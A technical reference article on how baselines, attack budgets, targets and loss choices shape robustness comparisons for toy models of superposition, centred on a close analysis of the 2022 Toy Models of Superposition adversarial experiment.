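# Choosing baselines for robustness comparisons in toy interpretability models

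## Toy models, superposition and what a robustness comparison needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Researchers often work on toy models, which are very small networks trained on synthetic data, so that they know in advance which properties of the input the network could represent. These properties are called features. For example, being written in French is a feature of a text. A network usually represents a feature as a direction in one of its hidden layers. Since 2022, several groups have used toy models to study superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and to test whether it makes networks easier to attack. They always do this by comparing a model's vulnerability with that of another model, the baseline, and how informative the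 result is depends heavily on which baseline they choose.

Researchers use toy models because nobody has a list of the features inside a large network. They have to estimate those features, for instance with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites hidden activations as a sparse sum of many learned directions), and errors in the estimate then mix with whatever they wanted to measure. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the report that set most of the conventions in this area, that toy models can be studied because "we do know what the features are". In such a model, superposition is what they call the "ground truth", not just a convenient reading of the weights. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a result on synthetic data holds for the chosen data generator,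 and that carrying it over to a trained network means checking feature statistics that nobody knows.

### The standard toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The quantity 1 − S is the density: with 100 features at density 0.1, a typical input has about ten active features. The network squeezes x into a hidden layer h of only m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

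h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and its column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. The transpose of W is used to reconstruct the features. The list b holds one adjustable offset (a bias) per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. With n = 100 and m = 20, the network has 2,100 adjustable numbers. Training lowers the squared error, the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². Elhage and colleagues also multiply each term by an importance weight, which can be omitted when all features matter equally.

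Almost everything of interest sits in the n-by-n matrix WᵀW. Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is

‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

The squared length ‖Wᵢ‖² is close to 1 if the model represents feature i and close to 0 if it doesn't. The dot products Wᵢ·Wⱼ measure how much other features leak into the readout of feature i, which is called interference. A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another, so a model that represents more than m features must have some interference. The sum of the squared lengths divided by m gives the number of features per dimension, a common measure of superposition. A value above 1 means that features share dimensions.

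Without the ReLU, the model is linear. Elhage and colleagues use this version as a baseline without superposition, because in a linear model every overlap between directions adds error that nothing can cancel. The best linear model keeps only the m most important features.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has n = 2, m = 1 and W = [1, −1], so the hidden layer is h = x₁ − x₂. With zero bias, the outputs are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only one feature is active, the model reconstructs the input perfectly because the ReLU removes the negative interference. For example, (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and returns (0.8, 0), and (0, 0.5) gives h = −0.5 and returns (0, 0.5). If both are active, the reconstruction is wrong, as when (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and returns (0.3, 0). This arrangement, with two features pointing in opposite directions, is called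 antipodal, and it works well if the features are rarely active together.

Shi and colleagues work out how rarely features must be active for superposition to have the lower error, using two features that are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The antipodal model errs only when both are on, which happens with probability p², and it then gets both wrong, so its expected squared error is 2p². A model that dedicates its one dimension to the first feature and outputs 0 for the second has an expected error of p. On this comparison, superposition has the lower error whenever p is below ½. But the bias can supply the dropped feature's average value instead of 0, as Shi and colleagues note, which improves the baseline. The antipodal model can also improve if its weights and bias may adjust.

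| Model | Expected squared error | At p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated, outputs 0 for the dropped feature | p | 0.40 |
| Antipodal, W = [1, −1], zero bias | 2p² | 0.32 |
| Dedicated, outputs the average for the dropped feature | p(1 − p) | 0.24 |
| Antipodal, best weights and bias (for p up to ½) | 2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²) | 0.22 |

The last row and the figures for p = 0.4 are this reference's own calculation. The two ways of storing the features stay the same throughout the table, but which one has the lower error changes with each row, because the experimenter has tuned them differently. These figures measure only reconstruction error, without an attacker.

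In larger models, five features can share two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon, where neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31. This interference is positive, so the ReLU alone does not remove it. A negative bias can push it below zero, but this also shrinks the true values a little.

### Attacks and defences

An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, chosen to do the most damage to the output. In an example from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, people still recognise an image as its original class, but the classifier assigns it to a class the attacker chose. The attack budget ε is the largest change allowed under a chosen measure of size. The L2 norm measures the straight-line length of the change, and the L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single input value. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019),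 a guide to testing defences, gives a common definition of robustness as the worst loss that any change within the budget can cause for each input, averaged over inputs.

In a model with superposition, few overlapping features are active at once on ordinary sparse data, and the bias cancels their small interference. An attacker can exploit the overlap by activating many of these features together. Suppose ten features each overlap a target feature by 0.3, and the target's bias is −0.2. Raising one of the ten by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the target's readout, which the bias cancels. Raising all ten by 0.1 adds 0.3, so the readout becomes 0.1 even though the target is absent from the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes this summation as the core of the mechanism.

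Researchers usually can't find the worst change exactly, so they search for a bad one. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes which direction of change raises the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, moves the result back inside the budget if it has gone outside, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is about the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. Attacks that need less computation take only one step.

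Any such search can miss damaging inputs that do exist, because the slope of the loss does not lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) quotes a definition of this problem, called *gradient masking*, in which a model "does not have useful gradients" for an attacker. Toy models are prone to it because of the ReLU. If an output is −0.1 before the ReLU, it is zero afterwards and stays zero under a tiny change to the input. The gradient through it is therefore zero, which gives PGD no indication that a somewhat larger change would make the output positive. Sparser data puts more outputs in this flat region, so masking tends to be worst in the models with the most superposition, which complicates comparisons with a dense baseline.

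Adversarial training is the best-known defence. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems. The inner search finds the change to the input that raises the loss most, and the outer training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input. In practice, many researchers mix attacked inputs with clean ones. The method tends to reduce accuracy on clean data.

### Why the link matters

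Robustness to small perturbations is an old problem, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still count it as largely unsolved in *Position*, a critical review of the field. Superposition is an obstacle to interpretability because it stops researchers from reading features off individual neurons and listing them all. If superposition caused vulnerability, the two problems would be partly the same. Reducing superposition would make networks easier to interpret and harder to attack, and more robust networks would have cleaner features.

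Gorton and Lewis take seriously the idea that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues, who first saw vulnerability rise with superposition in a toy model, were more hesitant and pointed to good alternative explanations that don't involve superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) takes an intermediate position, arguing that superposition is enough to produce vulnerability but may not be necessary for it. If other causes are also enough, a network without superposition could still be easy to attack. Interpretability also cannot replace a robustness test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined an image classifier whose gradients looked meaningful to people but which had little robustness.

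### What a comparison has to fix

Which of two models is more vulnerable can depend on how their clean and attacked scores are compared. Suppose an attack raises one model's error from 0.01 to 0.03 and another's from 0.10 to 0.14. The first model is more vulnerable by ratio, since its error triples while the other's grows by 40%, but the second is more vulnerable by difference (0.04 against 0.02). Both comparisons are correct, so a careful study reports the clean scores as well as the attacked ones.

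Every candidate for the reference model differs from the model under test in something besides superposition. A linear model lacks the ReLU, and a model with as many dimensions as features has more capacity. Gorton and Lewis train a model with the same architecture on fully dense features, so its training data is different.

The data affect a robustness comparison more than they may seem to, because toy-model studies often set the attack budget at 10% of the average input length. With 100 features, by this reference's calculation, the budget is about 0.58 at density 1 and about 0.18 at density 0.1, so the attacker of the dense model gets about three times as much in absolute terms. Whether that is fair is debatable, since the dense inputs are also larger, but the choice has to be deliberate.

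A robustness comparison also needs a loss and a target to score against. For a classifier the target is clear, because a slightly altered picture of a cat should still get the label "cat". The target is much less clear for a model that copies its input. Given x plus a change δ, a perfect copier returns x + δ, which has no error if the target is x + δ but an error as large as the attack if the target is the original x. The choice of loss matters too, because models may rank differently under squared error than under cross-entropy, which scores the probability that a classifier gives to the right class.

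Depth changes what a test can detect. In a one-layer toy model, the attacker can exploit overlap between features only once. Gorton and Lewis expect the damage to build up in deeper networks, because the false activations that an attack produces in one layer become the input to the next. Deeper networks may also amplify small changes for reasons unrelated to overlap.

Finally, the attack has to be about equally effective against both models, or the comparison will reflect differences in how well the attack works rather than in how robust the models are. Carlini and colleagues list some quick checks. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, a larger perturbation budget should never do worse than a smaller one, and random noise of the same size should do less damage than the attack. At a very large budget, a classifier's accuracy should fall to the level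 of guessing. A model that fails these checks is probably masking its gradients.

Even with all of this settled, the comparison can fail if the baseline score is too close to the top or bottom of the scale. Suppose a tutor wants to know whether coaching helps with arithmetic. If the uncoached class already averages 98 out of 100, a ceiling effect limits any coached class to a score about 2% higher, however good the coaching is. A floor effect occurs when the test is so hard that the uncoached class averages 1 and the coached class 3. The coached score is three times as high, but a few lucky guesses might account for the difference.

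If a reference classifier already gets every attacked input wrong, its robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) is zero, and a model with heavy superposition cannot do worse. If it also scores zero, the tie would look like evidence that superposition is harmless. With squared error, the risk is often the reverse. When the reference model's error under attack is close to zero, dividing by it turns trivial differences into large multiples. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success over a range of budgets, up to the point where every attack succeeds. Readers can then see whether either model could still have scored better or worse at the reported budget.

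## The 2022 experiment that compared vulnerability with a model without superposition

The first comparison of this kind appears in a few paragraphs of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues attacked toy models trained at different sparsities and measured their vulnerability relative to a model without superposition. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

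### Why overlap helps an attacker

The experiment started from an observation about the rows of WᵀW. Each row lists how much each input moves the readout of one feature. In a model without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), so an attacker can change that readout only by changing the first feature. With superposition, the row looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, ...), where ε is a small overlap between features, not the attack budget. These overlaps let the attacker also change the first readout through unrelated inputs.

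The overlaps can be large, although the notation makes them look small. Elhage and colleagues found that when all features are equally important and equally sparse, trained models sort them into small groups such as antipodal pairs, triangles and pentagons. Features overlap with others in their group and are at right angles to those outside it. The row for a feature in an antipodal pair is (1, −1, 0, 0, ...), so one unrelated input moves the readout as strongly as the feature itself does.

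More training data would not necessarily fix this. Even with unlimited sparse data, the best solution uses superposition, because the training loss is an average over typical inputs. Elhage and colleagues split that loss by the number of active features and showed that inputs with at most one active feature dominate it when the data are very sparse. With 100 features at density 0.001, by this reference's calculation, only about 0.5% of inputs have two or more active features. An attack that changes several features at once therefore produces a kind of input that contributed little to the training loss.

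### Deriving the attack from the weights

Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to an L2 norm of 10% of the average input norm. They first searched for attacks with gradient descent, but this worked poorly on extremely sparse data, where the ReLU outputs were zero 99% of the time. They attributed this to gradient masking. At density 0.001, about 90% of inputs with 100 features are entirely zero. If the biases are negative, every output for those inputs is in the flat part of the ReLU.

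They therefore worked out the attacks from the weights. Suppose the attacker adds a change δ of length λ. Before the ReLU, the readout of feature i moves by the dot product of row i with δ. For a given length, that product is largest when δ points along the row, which gives

δ = λ (WᵀW)ᵢ / ‖(WᵀW)ᵢ‖

and raises the readout by λ‖(WᵀW)ᵢ‖. Elhage and colleagues computed this attack for each feature and kept whichever one harmed the model most. The method needs no gradient of the loss, so flat regions cannot hide a weakness from it. It relies, however, on a single matrix linking input to output, and a deeper network with a ReLU in every layer has no such matrix. It also aims at one readout at a time, which need not be the best way to raise the total error.

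The length of a row thus determines how far an attacker can move a readout. The table gives that length for some of the arrangements found in the trained models, assuming every feature direction has length 1. The row lengths were calculated for this reference.

| Arrangement | Nonzero entries in a row of WᵀW | Length of the row | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
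| Tetrahedron | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Triangle | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| Antipodal pair | 1, −1 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Pentagon | 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 | 1.58 | 2.50 |

In every line, the squared length of the row equals the number of features per dimension. This follows from a second measure in the same paper. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature, roughly the fraction of a dimension it has to itself, as

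Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. If Wᵢ already has length 1, the denominator is the squared length of row i. An attack of length λ then adds up to λ²/Dᵢ to the squared error of one readout, against λ² for a feature with its own dimension.

### The threefold rise

Elhage and colleagues plotted vulnerability and features per dimension against sparsity in separate plots, and the two curves were closely parallel. They also plotted vulnerability directly against features per dimension and found a strong correlation.

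The algebra above explains much of this agreement. Under squared error, the damage to a single readout should grow in proportion to features per dimension, so a threefold rise would correspond to about three features per dimension. We therefore understand the mechanism better than we would from a correlation alone. But the close match adds little independent evidence, because both quantities come from the same matrix.

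The real models also have biases, which make the result depend on the budget. For example, a feature in a pentagon might have a bias of −0.1 and be absent from the input. If the output is scored against the original input, an attack at λ = 0.05 raises that feature's readout by 0.08, which the bias cancels, so the readout has no error. A model with a dedicated dimension and zero bias has a squared error of 0.0025. At λ = 0.18, the squared errors are nearly equal, at 0.034 for the pentagon and 0.032 for the dedicated dimension. At λ = 0.36, the pentagon's error is 1.7 times as large. These figures, calculated for this reference, suggest that superposition could look harmless, or even protective, at a small enough budget. The 2022 paper reports only the 10% budget.

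The denominator of the published ratio is harder to determine. The axis is labeled "Relative to Non-Superposition Model", which could mean a linear model or a ReLU model trained on dense data. Elhage and colleagues also don't give a formula for vulnerability, which might be the error under attack or the increase over the clean error.

For such a reference model, it matters a great deal whether the vulnerability score is based on total error or on the increase in error under attack. In their main study of equally important features, Elhage and colleagues used 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. On fully dense data, a model of that size keeps only 30 of 400 directions. By this reference's calculation, its squared error is about 30.8 on clean inputs and 32.2 under a 10% attack. The increase is about 1.3, or 4% of the clean error, so a score based on total error would mostly reflect how badly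 the model reconstructs its inputs. These numbers are only an illustration, because the adversarial part of the paper does not state the size of the models attacked.

Some critics argue that this test cannot harm a one-layer model without superposition. The models along the curve differ in data sparsity as well as superposition, so differences in their vulnerability may not be due to superposition alone.

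### Training against the attack

If superposition makes a model vulnerable, training the model to withstand attacks should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly. To save computation, they attacked one randomly chosen feature at a time during training instead of searching for the most damaging attack. Superposition fell, but removing it completely required attacks of 80% of the input norm, eight times the budget in the main experiment.

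An attack of that size is no longer a small change. With 100 features at density 0.1, it has a length of about 1.4, by this reference's calculation, while a single feature never exceeds 1. The attacker could therefore insert an entire feature that was absent from the input. Elhage and colleagues called such attacks unreasonably large and thought that stronger attacks might work better, but they did not pursue the idea because adversarial training was demanding and complicated.

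The main experiment varied sparsity, and both superposition and vulnerability changed in response. This small trial adds to that result because the experimenters applied pressure for robustness directly, and superposition fell. It would have been more informative to know how much superposition remained at moderate budgets, because a model might become fairly robust without losing all its overlaps.

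### More overlap or more features?

Critics object that the main result is a correlation with an obvious confounder. A network that represents more features might be easier to attack simply because it gives an attacker more features to use. If the number of hidden dimensions is fixed while sparsity varies, the number of represented features and the number per dimension are exactly proportional, so plotting vulnerability against either one can't separate the two explanations.

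The toy model's weights help separate the effect of superposition from the effect of the number of features. With five features in five dimensions, each row of WᵀW, the matrix that maps features to readouts, has length 1. With the same five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, each row has length 1.58. The attacker can perturb five features in both cases, but can cause 2.5 times as much squared error in a readout of the pentagon model (ignoring biases).

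A trained control would also be simple to build. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the hidden dimensions doubles the number of features a model learns when the input has many more features than the model has dimensions. Going from 30 to 60 hidden dimensions with 400 input features should therefore double the number of represented features and leave the number per dimension about the same. If vulnerability also stayed about the same, the total number of features could not explain vulnerability. The 2022 paper does not report this test.

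The confounder matters more in image classifiers, where a rival theory of adversarial examples applies. On that theory, as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* summarises it, attacks exploit patterns in the data that help predict the right answer but are easy to disturb. A classifier that learns more such patterns would be easier to attack, with or without superposition. That explanation doesn't apply to the standard toy data, because the features are independent of one another. Feature 2 gives no information about feature 1, so if changing feature 2 changes the readout of feature 1, the cause must be how the model stores them.

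One reply to the objection is that the 2022 result, though confounded, should still make the superposition account somewhat more credible, because the account predicts it. That seems right, but for large networks the gain in credibility is modest if the rival account predicts much the same pattern.

### Does features per dimension measure superposition?

Features per dimension uses squared weights, so it depends on their scale as well as on how features share dimensions. Doubling every weight quadruples it, but many classifiers would still make the same predictions. For example, if a ReLU network has no biases and ends in a softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, doubling one layer's weights doubles all the scores without changing their order. The same attacks would still change the predicted class, but the measured superposition would be four times as high.

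This objection fails for the 2022 model because the same matrix W compresses the input and reconstructs it. Doubling W makes WᵀW four times as large, so a model that returned 0.8 for an input of 0.8 would now return 3.2. Squared error penalises that heavily, so training keeps the length of a well-represented feature near 1. The model also has no final softmax to discard the scale. The correspondence is still only approximate, since Elhage and colleagues note that models with positive interference adjust the lengths of their weights to offset a negative bias.

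The objection applies to networks without this tied structure, so using the measure on them requires another way to fix the scale. One option is the feature dimensionality Dᵢ, which stays the same when the weights are doubled because its numerator and denominator are both multiplied by four. In the toy models, the two measures broadly agree.

The paper also gives no details of how the weights were initialised for the adversarial experiment. Standard software often scales the random starting weights to the width of the layer, so a measure based on weight size might partly reflect those starting weights. *Toy Model of Superposition*, an interactive browser version based on the original code notebook, lists a common initialisation scheme called Xavier or Glorot normal. The adversarial runs may have used a different scheme, but this one allows a rough check of how much initialisation could matter.

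Under that scheme, each weight starts as a random number with variance 2/(n + m). With 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, an untrained model would have about 1.86 features per dimension on average, close to the value for antipodal pairs. But its typical feature dimensionality, Dᵢ, would be only about 0.07, compared with 0.5 for an antipodal pair. Features per dimension can therefore be misleading if training stops early, and Dᵢ would reveal the problem. The 1.86 and 0.07 figures are this reference's own calculations.

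In the main study of equally important features, training seems to have gone far enough, because Elhage and colleagues found dimensionalities clustered at ¾, ⅔, ½, ⅖ and ⅜, which random starting weights would not produce. If every model in the adversarial experiment had the same width, an initialization scheme that depends on width would have given them all the same starting scale, so it could not by itself have made the curve rise with sparsity.

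Initialisation can still affect which arrangement a model learns. For one set of experiments with two features, Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at every setting and discarded the one with the highest loss. They also describe models with two hidden dimensions as particularly hard to optimise. A replication of the attack results would need to report results from several random initialisations and the spread between them.

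### What the paper claimed, and what others made of it

Elhage and colleagues claimed that superposition can make a toy model vulnerable, but they were "hesitant to speculate" about how much it contributes to adversarial examples in practice. They also found it "very unclear" which of their toy results would carry over to real networks.

The 2022 paper describes what someone could argue from a "superposition maximalist stance". On that view, robust models should perform worse, because they must give up superposition and represent fewer features, and they should be easier to interpret. Attacks might also transfer between models. This last prediction draws on the paper's experiments with correlated features, in which models tended to put features that never occur together in opposite directions and features that occur together at right angles. If correlations in the data largely determine which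 features overlap, two models trained on the same data may share the same weaknesses.

These predictions have limited value as tests because researchers had already seen the same effects in larger networks, and other accounts can explain them. For instance, adversarial training might lower accuracy simply because it restricts how a network can fit its data, and attacks might transfer because both networks learned the same fragile patterns. Outside toy models, deep, narrow networks can also be more robust than shallow, wide ones, which counts against the idea that superposition causes vulnerability, since narrow layers would seem to need more superposition.

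Later work has mostly built on the idea that overlap provides a mechanism for vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* criticises the rival theory for treating fragile patterns as fixed properties of the data, when the way a network encodes its features may also create weaknesses. The abstract of the paper's later version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claims only that vulnerability "can arise from superposition". The threefold rise in vulnerability reported in 2022 is compatible with both that claim and the stronger view that Gorton and Lewis explore. The toy model was built to have superposition and was attacked through its overlaps, so it cannot show how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

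## Why a one-layer copying model may be unable to fail the test

The threefold rise in vulnerability reported in 2022 is a ratio, and one critic argued that its denominator should be zero. A one-layer model without superposition copies each input feature to the matching output. If an attacker raises feature 3, output 3 rises by the same amount and no other output changes, so the squared error stays the same. Such a model is perfectly robust by construction, and a model with superposition can only match it or do worse.

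The argument needs four things to be true:

- The reference model's matrix WᵀW is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- The ReLU lets every change through.
- The experimenter scores the attacked output against the attacked input, and not against the original one.
- The 2022 ratio used a reference model of this kind.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows, but each of them can fail. The derivations and worked figures below are this reference's own.

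### Two targets for the same output

If an attacker adds a change δ of length λ to the original input x, an exact copier outputs x + δ. Its squared error is zero against the attacked input, as the critic said, and λ² against x. Using x as the target therefore penalizes the model for accurately copying the change.

In the toy model, the input values are the features themselves, so an attacker who raises feature 3 by 0.1 has made feature 3 larger. It is hard to say why a copying model should be penalized for reproducing that change. The penalty can still make sense if the toy model stands in for a classifier, whose correct label stays fixed under attack.

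A recent reading of the toy model supports using the attacked input as the target. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat the model as a set of very simple circuits in superposition, each of which copies one feature. The entries of WᵀW are then the effective weights between features. Some of these weights do the copying. Others, which Olah et al. call interference weights and describe as "essentially noise", exist only because features share dimensions. With the attacked input as the target, the error that the attack adds before the ReLU is (WᵀW − I)δ, where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting I removes the copying and leaves only the interference, which is what a test of superposition should measure.

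With either target, the exact copier is still a poor reference model because its score is known in advance. The score is λ² when the target is the original input, which gives the ratio a usable denominator, and 0 with the other target.

### What the 2022 paper says about the target

The 2022 paper does not make clear which target it used. Its training loss compares the output with whatever input the model received, and its section on attacks says only that Elhage and colleagues kept the candidate attack that "most harms model performance". The target was the attacked input if they passed the attacked inputs through the training loss unchanged, or the clean input if they kept the clean inputs as labels.

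The later study by Gorton and Lewis has the same gap. They write the loss under attack as L(x + εδ), with a single argument. Read literally, this is the model's error in reconstructing the attacked input, but authors often omit a fixed target from such formulas.

The published rise is finite, at slightly more than threefold, so the reference model's score cannot have been exactly zero. This rules out an exact copier scored against the attacked input. The target may still have been the attacked input if the reference model made some errors.

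### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon, an arrangement of five features of length 1 in two dimensions, illustrates the difference between the targets. Olah and colleagues found the pentagon in fully trained models at a density of 0.25.

To keep the algebra exact, suppose every feature has the value 0.5 and every bias is 0.5. The five directions cancel, so the hidden layer is zero and each output equals its bias, 0.5. The model has no clean error, and every ReLU is open, meaning that its input is comfortably above zero. (A model trained on sparse data would not choose these biases. They serve only to separate the effect of overlap from the effect of the ReLU.)

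An attacker using the 2022 method on the first feature adds a change δ of length λ along that feature's row of WᵀW, which has length √2.5, about 1.58. The first input rises by 0.63λ and the first output by 1.58λ, or 2.5 times as much. The other four outputs also move by 2.5 times as much as their inputs, so the whole output changes by 2.5δ.

If the target is the original input, the total squared error is (2.5λ)² = 6.25λ², compared with λ² for a model that gives each of the five features its own dimension. If the target is the attacked input, 1δ of the change is correct and 1.5δ is interference, so the error is 2.25λ², compared with 0 for the model with five dimensions.

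Subtracting the copier's score only reduces 6.25λ² to 5.25λ², which is still more than twice the other result, 2.25λ². The correct part of the change and the interference point in the same direction, so squaring their sum adds a cross term of 3λ² that depends on both. An experimenter who uses the original target and reports the increase over a copier will therefore overstate the damage from interference.

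The ratio of 2.25 to 0 is undefined, and small training errors make it misleading. If training left the copier's diagonal weights at 1.01 instead of 1, its error would be 0.0001λ² and the pentagon would look 22,500 times as vulnerable. At 1.02, the pentagon would look 5,625 times as vulnerable. The pentagon is the same in both cases, so the ratio depends only on how long someone trained the reference model.

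### Why vulnerability follows features per dimension

The pentagon's 2.5 is simply five features divided by two dimensions, and the same thing happens whenever features are evenly spread. Suppose a model represents n features with directions of length 1, and no part of the hidden space is more crowded than any other. In matrix terms,

WWᵀ = (n/m) I

The constant has to be n/m because the diagonal entries of WWᵀ add up to the sum of the squared lengths, which is n, and there are m of them. Multiplying WᵀW by itself then gives

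(WᵀW)(WᵀW) = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)W = (n/m) WᵀW

The i-th diagonal entry is the squared length of row i on the left and n/m on the right, since ‖Wᵢ‖² = 1. Row i therefore has length √(n/m), so an attack of length λ along it moves the attacked output by λ√(n/m) and adds λ²(n/m) to the squared error there. For a copier, an attack of the same length adds λ² to the squared error at the attacked output. The ratio of these two increases is n/m, the number of features per dimension.

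The same identity means WᵀW multiplies the attack by n/m. If every ReLU is active, the total squared error is (n/m)²λ² measured against the original input and (n/m − 1)²λ² measured against the attacked input.

If the features are spread unevenly, the average squared row length is higher than n/m. The worst case can be higher still, because the attacker picks the most crowded place. For example, a model with 30 hidden dimensions might hold one pentagon and 28 antipodal pairs. That is 61 features, or 2.03 per dimension, but an attack on the pentagon reaches 2.5. Small departures from the line are therefore likely, and the upward slope is close to guaranteed.

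Anyone with the trained weights could therefore have predicted the parallel between the two 2022 curves without attacking any inputs. The experiment did show that training on sparse data produces weights of this kind, but the rest of the paper had already shown that without attacks.

### What the ReLU and the bias change

In a sparse model, most outputs are at or below the ReLU's cutoff, so the ReLU removes negative interference under attack much as it does on clean inputs. The critic assumed instead that every change to the input reaches the output.

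The table compares open ReLUs with the case where all the features in a group are absent and the biases are zero. The attacker uses the 2022 method in every row, and the entries are total squared errors in units of λ².

| Arrangement | Features per dimension | Open, original target | Open, attacked target | Absent, original target | Absent, attacked target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
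| Tetrahedron | 1.33 | 1.78 | 0.11 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Triangle | 1.50 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Antipodal pair | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Pentagon | 2.50 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 2.98 | 1.60 |

When features are absent and the target is the original input, the total error of each of the first four arrangements exactly equals its number of features per dimension. All interference in these arrangements is negative, so the ReLU removes every change except the one to the attacked output. The pentagon's error exceeds its 2.5 features per dimension because the attacked feature overlaps positively with its two neighbours, so their outputs rise too.

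That column best matches a vulnerability curve that closely tracks features per dimension. This is only circumstantial support for the view that Elhage and colleagues scored against the original input, because their reference model may not have been a copier, for reasons discussed below. But with open ReLUs, the curve should have risen as the square of features per dimension.

Clipping also means that an exact copier is not perfectly robust, even by the critic's own standard. If an attacker pushes an absent feature to −λ, the ReLU returns 0. The copier's error is then λ² against the attacked input and zero against the original, the reverse of the result without clipping. An experimenter could forbid such attacks because toy features are never negative, but the 2022 description includes no such limit, and the formula lowers some inputs whenever overlaps are negative.

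The sign of the attack matters for the pentagon as well. Gorton and Lewis warn that the 2022 attack is best for a single output but may be weak when the score sums over all outputs. With open ReLUs and evenly spread features, this worry is unfounded, since no attack of length λ can do more than (n/m)²λ² total damage. With absent features, it has some basis, because an attack aimed midway between two neighbouring corners of the pentagon does 3.27λ² of damage against the original target, about 10% more than the 2.98λ² in the table.

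If an absent feature has a negative bias b, an attack of length λ changes its output only when λ exceeds |b|/√(n/m). The attack does more damage than it would to a dedicated dimension with zero bias only when λ exceeds |b|/(√(n/m) − 1). For a pentagon with a bias of −0.1, these thresholds are 0.063 and 0.17. Below the lower threshold, which model scores better depends on whether error is measured against the original or the attacked input. At λ = 0.05, the pentagon has an error of zero against the original input and the copier has 0.0025, while against the attacked input the pentagon has 0.0025 and the copier has zero.

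Whether a real experiment lands above the threshold depends partly on the number of input features. Elhage and colleagues found that this number hardly affects what the model learns, as long as it is much larger than the number of hidden dimensions. It does affect the attack budget, which at density 0.1 is about 0.18 with 100 input features and 0.36 with 400. The same pentagon with the same bias would look about as robust as a dedicated dimension in the smaller experiment and clearly less robust in the larger one.

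### A reference model that ignores most of its inputs

The exact copier needs as many hidden dimensions as features, but the 2022 reference model may well have had far fewer, like the dense reference model of Gorton and Lewis. A model with 20 hidden dimensions and 100 features, as theirs has, can't be the identity, because 80 of the 100 directions in the input never reach the output.

The attack comparison by Gorton and Lewis gives all features equal importance, so a model trained on dense data need not copy 20 features and ignore 80. It would do roughly that if the features differed in importance, as a linear model would. Dense features that are independent and equally important vary by the same amount in every direction, so keeping the original features gives no lower loss than keeping mixtures of them. Each feature has a variance of 1/12, and a linear model that keeps any 20 directions,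 with suitable biases, has a loss of 80/12, or about 6.7. The ReLU makes almost no difference on dense data because the outputs stay well above zero.

With five dense features and two dimensions, a model can keep features 1 and 2 and drop the rest, for an expected squared error of 3/12 = 0.25. It can also arrange all five features as a pentagon and shrink their directions from length 1 to length 0.63. WᵀW is then an exact projection onto two dimensions (it leaves some directions untouched and deletes the others), and the error is again 0.25. In the pentagon model, the other four features account for 60% of the variation in each readout. Yet its features-per-dimension score is exactly 1, which normally means no superposition.

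So the reference model may contain a lot of interference. When the shrunken pentagon is attacked with the 2022 method and the ReLUs are active, its squared error against the original input grows by λ², compared with 6.25λ² for the full-sized pentagon. The two models have identical angles between features and differ only in the length of their weights. The ratio of the two error increases would measure how strongly the weights amplify the input, even though the axis would be labeled "superposition".

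Feature dimensionality, the scale-free measure from the 2022 paper, gives a different result. It averages 0.2 per feature for a reference model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, which is lower than for the full-sized pentagon. Elhage and colleagues knew about the underlying problem. They say that the dense model represents features with "arbitrary directions", and that this is why their plots show no cluster of features with a whole dimension each.

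The ignored directions also determine how robust the reference model looks. The table gives its average squared error on clean dense inputs and under a 10% attack, for 100 features and 20 dimensions.

| Target | Clean | 2022 attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Attacked input | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |

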